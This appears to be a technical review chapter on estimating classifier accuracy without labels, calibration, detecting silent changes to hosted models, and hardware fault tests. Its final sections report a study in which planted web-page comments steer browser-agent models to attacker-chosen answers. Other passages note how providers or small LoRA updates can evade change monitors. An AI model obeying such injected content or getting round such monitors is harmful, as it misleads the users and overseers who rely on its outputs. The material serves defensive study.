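No method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data can work for every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that even a defender who knows the labelled clean distribution and the distribution of live inputs perfectly cannot always determine a classifier's accuracy on the live inputs. To do so for an arbitrary classifier, the defender must also assume enough about the shift to fix how likely each label is for each live input. If two sets of label probabilities remain possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each, and the defender cannot tell from unlabelled data which is correct.

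Suppose a classifier looks for one marker in a scan and answers "ill" when it finds it. In the clean data, half the patients are ill, and the marker appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The classifier is right 80% of the time. At a new hospital, the share of scans with the marker falls from 60% to 36%. This could happen in two ways:

- The marker means the same as before, so 75% of patients with it and 12.5% of patients without it are ill. Accuracy is then 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875, or 83%. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
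- The illness is rarer, at 10% of patients, but ill and healthy patients have the marker as often as before. Accuracy is then 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.70, or 72%. This is label shift.

The scans look the same in both cases. If the classifier was perfectly calibrated on the clean data, its MSP is 0.75 with the marker and 0.875 without it, so average confidence and DoC both estimate accuracy at 83%. That is correct under covariate shift and 11 points too high under label shift.

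According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The paper studies cases in which the population changes and the data also become faulty, as could happen if a hospital began treating older patients in the month its scanner developed a fault. For classifiers that make safety decisions, *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) states that the mean score within each predicted class equals the share of correct decisions, but only while the score is calibrated to current traffic. Drift worsens that calibration, and an attacker who controls the inputs can deliberately break it.

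A small labelled sample of live data is the best protection. If a defender labels 200 random live inputs and accuracy is near 86%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2.5 points, which is small enough to reveal an error of 11 points but not an error of 2 points.

### Separate corrections for each class

A model trained mostly on common classes tends to be overconfident when it predicts one of them and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. A single correction for all classes can get the total right while increasing the errors within classes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* therefore fits a separate temperature, DoC correction or ATC threshold for each predicted class. The paper tests this on 197 shifts, using photographs of skin lesions from several institutions and versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with rare classes. The table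 shows average errors in percentage points.

| Estimator | One setting for all classes | One setting per predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| DoC | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| ATC | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 4.5 | 2.9 |

Separate settings matter more when accuracy is the wrong measure. If 95% of moles are harmless, a classifier that calls every mole harmless is 95% accurate and finds no cancers. Calibrated probabilities also allow a defender to estimate measures that would expose this failure. For two classes, *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) adds up the expected number of each outcome. Where *p* is the probability of the positive class and *t* the threshold for predicting it,

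$$\widehat{\mathrm{TP}}=\sum_{p\ge t}p,\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{FP}}=\sum_{p\ge t}(1-p),\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{FN}}=\sum_{p<t}p,\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{TN}}=\sum_{p<t}(1-p)$$

If a classifier assigns four inputs probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 of being positive, and the threshold is 0.5, it predicts two positives. Of these, the expected number of true positives is 1.7 and the expected number of false positives is 0.3. The expected number of missed positives among the two predicted negatives is 0.4. The estimated F1 score is 2 × 1.7 / (2 × 1.7 + 0.3 + 0.4), or 0.83.

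Class-specific settings reduced the average error of the estimated F1 score across the 197 shifts from 21.3 to 14.0 points, and the average error of the estimated precision from 31.2 to 27.0 points. Errors this large could still mislead a hospital about whether a classifier is safe to use. Class-specific settings also need enough labelled examples of each class, so the researchers suggest that rare classes share a setting.

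*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence with dispersity, which measures how widely the predictions spread over the classes. A broken model that confidently assigns every input to one class has high average confidence but very low dispersity. Dispersity can also be low when the model is working correctly, for instance if nearly all of today's patients have the same condition.

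### Detecting that the model has changed

The estimators above assume that the model is still the one the defender measured on clean data. If someone replaces the model or changes its temperature, the old clean accuracy and threshold no longer apply. Harder inputs and a damaged model can both lower confidence on live data, so the defender can't identify the cause from the drop alone. The defender can distinguish them by sending the model a fixed set of inputs, because any lasting change in the outputs must then come from the model or the system that runs it.

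Chauvin and colleagues do this for language models with their log-probability test, using the letter "x" as the fixed input. Log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because providers batch them with other customers' requests and run them on different graphics cards, both of which can alter the rounding.

Providers return only the most likely 5 to 20 tokens, so a token may be missing from some responses. In that case, Chauvin and colleagues fill the gap with the lowest log-probability in the response. With M tokens in total, the score that compares two dates is

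$$S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\bigr|$$

where a̅ᵢ and b̅ᵢ are token i's average log-probabilities on the two dates. If one token's average moves from −0.20 to −0.26 and another's from −2.10 to −1.90, S is (0.06 + 0.20)/2 = 0.13.

The permutation test compares S with its values for random splits of the pooled responses. Ten responses from each date allow 184,756 splits, so even small samples can give strong evidence.

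S uses absolute differences, so rises and falls in confidence count equally. If the first token's average had moved from −0.20 to −0.14, the model would have become more confident, but S would be the same. This is an advantage over a test for low confidence, since some kinds of corruption raise confidence.

### How small a change the test can find

The benchmark includes 290 altered models, made up of 58 variants of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Chauvin and colleagues fine-tuned some for 1 to 512 steps, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They compared their method with two alternatives. One measures accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compares the text of longer replies to 25 prompts.

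| Method | AUROC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two methods differ much more clearly in cost than in AUROC, where their intervals overlap. The cost covers one sample an hour for each prompt, so collecting ten new responses to the letter "x" takes ten hours. Longer prompts hardly helped, as the longest of the 16 tested, at 33 tokens, had an AUROC about one point higher than the shortest.

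The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it did much worse on low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The alternatives also did poorly on LoRA. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to how little LoRA changed the weights. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step, and even 256 steps moved them only about as far as one ordinary step. The learning rate was very low, so a LoRA update large enough to plant a useful backdoor may be easier to detect than the updates tested. The benchmark contains no backdoors, so it cannot test this.

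A fault that affects only some of a provider's servers is also easy to miss. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. If each request has a 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, there is about a 17% chance that none of ten requests will reach one.

### Monitoring 189 services

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 model endpoints from ten providers. They sent each one the letter "x" every hour for up to several months and collected more than 1.7 million responses.

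Hourly testing needs a strict threshold, because at the usual 5% significance level it would produce about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint even if nothing changed. They compared each set of 24 responses with the 24 before it, computed S, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. Because the baseline moves forward with time, this rule suits sudden changes but could miss a slow drift. Comparing new responses with a permanent set of early ones would help catch such a drift.

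The rule flagged 37 suspected changes in 29 endpoints at seven providers, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay fixed. There is no record of the true changes, so the number of correct alarms is unknown. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the two that declined said it makes changes regularly.

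A planted backdoor, a security fix and a new graphics card could all set off the same alarm. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how it split text into tokens. An alarm is therefore a reason to run slower tests, such as measuring accuracy on labelled questions and searching for backdoor triggers.

The provider can also prevent the test from working by not returning log-probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. A dishonest provider could recognize the test prompt, the letter "x", and return stored values, though a defender can make this harder by changing the prompt. The test can miss changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

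### When the provider returns only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for log-probabilities by using border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have nearly equal logits. Each of these tokens has a probability of about one half if all other tokens are very unlikely.

A low temperature makes such prompts very sensitive to small changes. With two tokens whose logits differ by δ, the first has probability

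$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

at temperature T. If δ rises from 0 to 0.05, p rises from 0.50 to only 0.51 at a temperature of 1, but to 0.993 at a temperature of 0.01. The model used to give either token and now almost always gives the same one. On a prompt with a clear favourite, the same small change would have no visible effect.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. They store 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later compare them with three new answers to each. Three answers to one border input agree by chance a quarter of the time, so a test with only one would be unreliable. With five, the three answers to every input would agree by chance in only about one in 1,000 tests.

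This method had an AUROC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine models and cost $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. The $2.20 covers a complete set of new answers every hour, so it is not directly comparable with the $0.14 for log-probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public record confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers could not establish the cause of most of the others.

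### Tests for hardware faults

A defender who runs the model on their own chip can design a more sensitive input than a single letter. Ahmed and Tahoori (2024) do this in *Few-Shot Testing* for chips that store weights in memristors, devices whose electrical conductance represents a number. Heat, wear and manufacturing defects can change these stored values.

As in their 2023 test, the chip processes one artificial input. Here they adjust the input until the intact network gives all its classes nearly equal logits. Damage pushes the logits apart, so the test raises an alarm if their standard deviation later exceeds a limit slightly above its original value. Equal logits give the lowest possible MSP, 1/K, so a fault would tend to raise the MSP on this input, and a monitor that looked only for falling confidence would miss it.

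They tested four types of fault. A bit flip changes one binary digit of a weight, and a level flip changes the stored state of the whole weight. The other two add random noise to the conductance, which grows with the size of the weight in one case and is independent of it in the other. The table shows coverage, the percentage of 1,000 damaged copies that the test detects, at the mildest of five levels of damage.

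| Fault | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-201, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that grows with the weight | 98.2 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Noise independent of the weight | 98.1 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Bit flips | 97.2 | 96.8 | 99.5 |
| Level flips | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |

At the most severe level, coverage was 100% in all 12 cases. The test missed up to 5% of damaged networks when the damage lowered accuracy by half a percentage point or less, but those misses do little harm. Coverage was also lower when the noise affected only a tenth of the layers, falling to 88.8% in one test of ResNet-20.

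These figures do not include a false-alarm rate, because coverage counts only damaged networks. Coverage is also very sensitive to the limit. For one CIFAR-10 network, it was 100% with the limit 0.40 above the intact value, 66% at 0.44 and 2% at 0.46. An engineer should therefore run the test many times on healthy chips, at different temperatures, before setting the limit.

The test needs only one stored input and, for most classifiers, one run of the network, but normal work has to pause while it runs. *EPSILON* avoids the pause by using the confidence of ordinary predictions. It is designed for chips that save energy by computing approximately, and for networks with several exits, each of which can produce a prediction before the input reaches the last layer. The procedure has three steps:

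1. If the MSP at any exit exceeds a threshold, return that prediction and skip the fault check.
2. If every exit is below the threshold, compare each layer's weights with stored statistics from the fault-free network, including their mean, spread and share of zeros.
3. If a layer differs too much, move its outlying weights to the nearest normal value and repeat the prediction.

An unfamiliar input may trigger the second step, but that check finds no fault if the weights match their stored statistics. The reported average accuracy is up to 80% with permanent faults at a rate of 50%. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. It limits the chance of missing a fault to exp(−α²/2p), where p is the fault rate and α, at most 1, is the importance of the layer. At a fault rate of 50%, the limit is 37% for the most important layer and 78% for a layer half as important.

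The first step is also a weakness, because large errors in the weights can make a network give wrong answers with high confidence. If a fault raises one exit's MSP above the threshold for a wrong answer, *EPSILON* returns that answer without examining the weights. Checking the weights at regular intervals, whatever the confidence, would fix this but require some extra computation.

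## Errors made with high confidence

A classifier can be wrong with high confidence even when its weights are intact and nobody has planted a backdoor. Such errors can come from ordinary training, from inputs far from the training data, or from inputs an attacker has altered.

### Training after the examples are learned

The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the model gives the training labels higher probabilities, even after it classifies every training example correctly. At that point, doubling all the logits would lower the loss without changing any prediction. Further training therefore tends to make the logits larger.

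The table shows the effect for an invented two-class model. The model is right on every training example and on 90% of test inputs, and the gap between its two logits is the same for every input.

| Gap between the logits | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.602 |

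The test loss is lowest when confidence matches the 90% accuracy, but the training loss falls all the way down the table.

Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. After they lowered the learning rate partway through training, the loss on test images soon began to rise, while the test error still fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest test loss would have given better probabilities but a less accurate classifier. Expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher in deeper and wider networks, and in those with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues do not claim that these choices caused the overconfidence.

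Temperature scaling is a natural remedy for overconfidence because it shrinks all the logits by the same factor. In the invented example, a temperature of 2.73 reduces the gap from 6 to 2.2 and the confidence to 90%. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers were nearly equal, which suggests that most of the overconfidence arose because the logits were all too large by a similar factor. A single temperature lowered the ECE from 6.3% to 2.0% for an ImageNet network and from 8.0% to 4.1% for a newsgroup classifier. It did not help a Reuters classifier whose ECE was already below 1%.

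Temperature scaling corrects average confidence but doesn't identify which confident answers are wrong. With two classes, it leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so a defender who accepts the most confident 80% of answers accepts the same errors as before.

### Later image models

Some later models did not show the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on images from a shifted distribution.

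The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences. When Minderer and colleagues increased it from 1.3 million to 300 million images for one network, the ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 1.85%. They suspected that architecture mattered more.

Hekler and colleagues later found that newer models such as ConvNeXt were underconfident. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set, the expected calibration error of the newer models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets underconfidence but worsens overconfidence. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the newer models on photographs of skin lesions, the models lost this advantage, and their calibration worsened as distortions reduced accuracy. Because the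 architecture was the same, they attribute the earlier robustness to training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data, though they did not test the possible causes separately.

### Language models after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after this further training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table shows results for four of the models, in percent.

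| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 |

Across all six models, ECE rose by an average of 15.8 points. The further training accounted for 13.1 points and the chat format for the rest. The reported ECE covers all four answer options, so these figures are not directly comparable with an ECE for predicted classes alone.

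The training objective offers one explanation. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between questions for which answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right otherwise. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. But if reinforcement learning gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, a model that chooses A with probability *q* earns on average

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

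This is highest at *q* = 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though A is wrong 30% of the time.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from a more general theory, which predicts calibration after cross-entropy training. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but doesn't rule it out. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores encourage confident guessing.

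Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found a partial remedy that needs no retraining. They showed each model an answer, asked whether it was right, and measured the probability of "true". That probability averaged 15.8 points higher when they presented the answer as the model's own than when they presented it as the user's. Presenting it as the user's lowered the ECE by 9.8 points. This helps a defender who asks a model to check an answer, but does not change the MSP of the original answer.

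### When a fitted temperature stops working

Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to fit the temperature come from the same distribution as the data the model will later receive. Suppose the invented model above, with its temperature of 2.73, receives blurred inputs. If its accuracy falls to 60% but the gap between its logits stays at 6, its confidence remains at 90%. The right temperature would now be 14.8, but the defender cannot find it from clean data.

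*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a satellite image classifier was overconfident on images with simulated cloud. Fitting a temperature on clean images barely changed the expected calibration error on the cloudy images, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Combining several classifiers helped only partly. A classifier based on a Gaussian process, a statistical method that models uncertainty directly, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud with similar accuracy.

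### Confidence far from the training data

Some overconfidence comes from how a network extends its predictions beyond the training data. Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that such a network becomes almost certain about nearly any input if all its values are multiplied by a large enough number. In outline, the argument is:

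1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input.
2. Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the path eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
3. In that region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The gap between two classes is therefore

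$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

4. The class with the largest v_k·x eventually leads all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Its softmax probability therefore approaches 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical v vectors in the region, which almost always holds for a trained network. It also excludes rare directions in which two classes tie.

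Suppose there are two classes, (v_k − v_j)·x is 0.5 and a_k − a_j is −1. At α = 10 the logit gap, α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j), is 4 and the MSP is 0.982. At α = 30 the gap is 14 and the MSP is above 0.99999. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because with a temperature of 10 the MSP reaches the same values when α is about ten times larger. Softmax is not the only cause, since Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to stored examples, approach equal probabilities far from the data.

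The theorem applies directly to inputs without fixed limits, such as some sensor readings. A range check before classification would catch a faulty sensor that reports 100 times the normal value. Image pixels have fixed limits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee high confidence on any valid image.

Classifiers still often assign high confidence to meaningless images, as the 2016 noise tests showed. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Many of these images had pixel values outside the valid range, but after they moved the values back into range, at least 98.7% of the images still had confidence above 95%.

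Their remedy, ACET, trains the network to be uncertain about noise. It adds a second term to the loss that penalizes high confidence on noise images and on images close to them. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without ACET.

| Unfamiliar images | Average confidence, ordinary | Average confidence, ACET | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 82.7 | 100.0 |
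| House numbers | 80.0 | 26.3 | 85.0 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 74.5 | 87.2 | 85.8 |

With ten classes, 10% is the lowest possible confidence. ACET did not reduce accuracy on familiar images, but it did not help with unfamiliar photographs that resembled the training data. Confidence still rose to 99.9% when the researchers scaled the noise far enough, as the theorem predicts.

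### Healthy models with unusual confidence

Some training choices change confidence without damaging the model, which can cause false alarms in a test based on average confidence on clean inputs. The best-known example is label smoothing, which replaces the correct class's target of 1 with 1 − s + s/K, where *s* is the smoothing strength and K is the number of classes, and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The earlier bit-error results showed that a healthy network trained with label smoothing can have the same average confidence as a damaged network trained without it.

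Distillation can have a similar effect. It trains one model to reproduce another's probabilities, often at a raised temperature. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match, so the new model may inherit the first one's overconfidence or underconfidence.

A table in the supplement to Krumpl and colleagues' study shows how much a training recipe can matter. All the networks in it are uncorrupted ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet.

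| Training recipe | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 3.6% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 20.4% |
| timm A1 | 80.1% | 8.7% |
| timm A1h | 80.2% | 43.8% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 41.3% |

For the last two networks, most of the gap between confidence and accuracy must be underconfidence. A network with 80.9% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 19.1 points, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. If the TorchVision 2 network is underconfident in every bin, its average confidence is about 40%. A defender who compared its confidence with that of networks trained by the original recipe would wrongly conclude that it was badly damaged, although it is the most accurate model in the table.

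Label smoothing also makes individual errors harder to find. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) compared image classifiers trained with different strengths of smoothing but otherwise identically. On ImageNet, every smoothed network had to reject almost all its answers to keep the error rate among accepted answers to 1%. In one street scene, a smoothed network labelled part of a pavement as road with very high confidence, while an unsmoothed network made the same mistake but was much less certain.

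The cause lies in how strongly smoothing pushes down the top logit during training. Let *q* be the true probability that the predicted class is right. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on that class's logit of

$$s\left(q-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With 1,000 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the downward push on the logit is about 0.095 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being right, but only 0.030 for one with a 30% chance. Smoothing therefore lowers the logits of predictions that are likely to be right more than those of predictions that are likely to be wrong. The ranking would stay the same if the network fitted every input perfectly, but real networks fit some inputs poorly and remain too confident about them.

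Xia and colleagues recover most of the lost performance by dividing each input's logits by a measure of their overall size. Unlike a temperature, this divisor differs between inputs, so it can correct the ranking. They warn that some papers don't mention label smoothing because it is so common in ImageNet training, so a defender should also check the training code.

### Misleading web pages

An attacker can optimize an input for high confidence. The ordinary networks that Hein and colleagues tested were almost 100% confident on average about such inputs. Backdoor triggers can also raise confidence. With language models, an attacker may only need to add a false statement to something the model reads.

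In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence can guard against this. They studied four decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing out their reasoning: Jev 1.13, Jev 1.14, GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1. A browser agent can use such a model to choose its next click in a fraction of a second. TypeSafe AI, the developer of Jev, trained it with reinforcement learning meant to make its probabilities match how often it is right.

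The benchmark contains 1,440 tasks, covering six kinds of calculation at eight levels of difficulty. In each task, the model has to use figures on a web page to find the right answer and click it. Every page has a clean version and two misleading ones, one with an outside comment that gives a false answer and one with an outside comment that misrepresents the data. The original figures stay on the page, so the right answer never changes.

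On clean pages, mean accuracy was 91.0% and mean ECE was 2.6%. Mean ECE rose to 36.7% with false answers and 36.1% with misrepresented data. In 81.2% of tasks, at least one of the two comments led the model to the attacker's chosen answer. The table shows accuracy and average confidence, in percent.

| Model | Clean: accuracy | Confidence | False answer: accuracy | Confidence | Misrepresented data: accuracy | Confidence |
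|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 36.8 | 83.4 | 36.6 | 76.0 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 27.2 | 79.9 |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0 | 76.6 | 33.8 | 79.4 | 45.0 | 54.8 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6 | 90.4 | 43.0 | 89.3 | 40.4 | 79.0 |

False answers lowered average accuracy across the models by more than 42 points but average confidence by only about 4. The difference-of-confidences method would estimate accuracy at about 87%, but actual accuracy was 49%. Luna Decisions' average confidence rose while its accuracy fell by more than half.

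Li and colleagues then looked at tasks that each model had answered correctly on the clean page, and split the new errors at a confidence of 0.8. Errors at or above this threshold outnumbered those below it in six of the eight combinations of model and comment. The exceptions were Jev 1.14 with false answers and Luna Decisions with misrepresented data. For Microsoft Decision-1 with false answers, 85% of the errors were above the threshold.

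A stricter threshold did not solve the problem. The next table shows how many of Jev 1.13's accepted answers were wrong.

| Confidence required | Clean pages | False answer | Misrepresented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 of 1,440 (5%) | 910 of 1,440 (63%) | 913 of 1,440 (63%) |
| 0.80 | 9 of 1,251 (0.7%) | 696 of 924 (75%) | 586 of 700 (84%) |
| 0.95 | 2 of 1,091 (0.2%) | 464 of 484 (96%) | 317 of 350 (91%) |

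On clean pages, the 0.80 threshold removed most errors and few right answers. On pages with false answers, it accepted 76% of the wrong answers but only 43% of the right ones. Raising it to 0.95 reduced accepted errors but left only 20 right answers. Accepting low-confidence answers instead would not help, because the defender doesn't know which pages are misleading and would lose the threshold's benefit on clean ones.

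Comments that gave false answers worked more often on hard calculations, which the models were less able to do themselves. Comments that misrepresented the data worked more often on easy calculations, probably because the models calculated correctly from the wrong figures.

### Instructions and brief reasoning

Li and colleagues told the models to ignore outside information. For Jev 1.13, this cut the attacks' average success rate from 62% to 10% and brought the ECE below 4% with both kinds of comment. For Luna Decisions, the success rate fell only from 53% to 42%. The instruction also doesn't suit tasks that depend on outside comments, such as summarizing a forum discussion. Telling the models to weigh comments cautiously against the original data made false answers less successful, but made misrepresented data more successful against three of the four models.

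Another comparison, on 48 of the tasks, tested Luna Decisions against GPT-6 Luna, a general chat model built on the same base model. GPT-6 Luna can write out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows the results with the cautious instruction.

| Model and reasoning | Accuracy, clean pages | Accuracy, misleading pages | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 77.1% | 38.5% | 0.29 s |
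| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 87.5% | 68.8% | 1.19 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, low effort | 100% | 95.8% | 1.94 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, high effort | 100% | 99.0% | 1.87 s |

At low effort, GPT-6 Luna wrote an average of only 28 reasoning tokens. Its accuracy on misleading pages was 57 points higher than that of Luna Decisions, and its delay was 1.65 seconds longer. Switching to the chat model without reasoning accounted for 30 points and 0.9 seconds of these increases, and reasoning added the other 27 points and about 0.75 seconds.

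The sample was small, and each task needed only one click, with the correct data in view. Brief reasoning may help less when the page doesn't contain the information needed to refute a false claim. The comparison measured accuracy but not calibration. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, written reasoning can break calibration, because the model may not know what it will answer before it reasons. A defender who adds reasoning therefore needs to retest the confidence scores.

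### Checks for confident errors

Before relying on a threshold, a defender can test it on pairs of clean and attacked inputs, recording accuracy, average confidence and ECE separately for each kind of attack. Testing only one kind can be misleading. Jev 1.14, for example, had an ECE of 6.9% with false answers but 52.8% with misrepresented data. The test set should include both easy and hard tasks, since an attack may work on only one of them.

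A defender should also examine accepted answers. Many monitoring systems send only low-confidence answers to reviewers, who never see the confident errors. If a random sample of 300 accepted answers contains no errors, the defender can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted answers is below 1%. But if attacks are rare, that sample may contain few or no attacks, so reviewers should also take a separate sample of answers that relied on outside content. If the accepted answers in this second sample are wrong more often than the sample as a whole, the threshold is raising the error rate among the answers it accepts.

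The defender can then combine confidence with a second signal. Entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities add little here, because they come from the same output as the MSP. In *FAST*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) use the network's internal features instead. They found that some features contribute little to confident right answers but a lot to confident wrong ones. Their method switches off these features for the predicted class, recalculates the probabilities and ranks the inputs by the new uncertainty. When testers could label only a few inputs, this ranking exposed nearly 14% more errors than ranking by the original output.

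Chen and colleagues' score still comes from the same network, so an input that distorts all the relevant features could defeat it. A check that does not depend on the suspect content is safer. For the browser tasks, a short program could recalculate the answer from the original figures, or a second model could answer without seeing the outside comments. If the two answers differ, the agent can stop and ask a person, regardless of the confidence score.

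The benefit of adding a second check to a confidence threshold depends on whether both miss the same errors. Suppose 76% of errors pass the threshold, as with Jev 1.13 and false answers, and the second check misses 20% of all errors. If the two fail independently, about 15% of errors pass both. If every error that the second check misses also has high confidence, 20% pass both, and the threshold adds no protection. The defender should therefore measure how many of the confident errors the second check catches.
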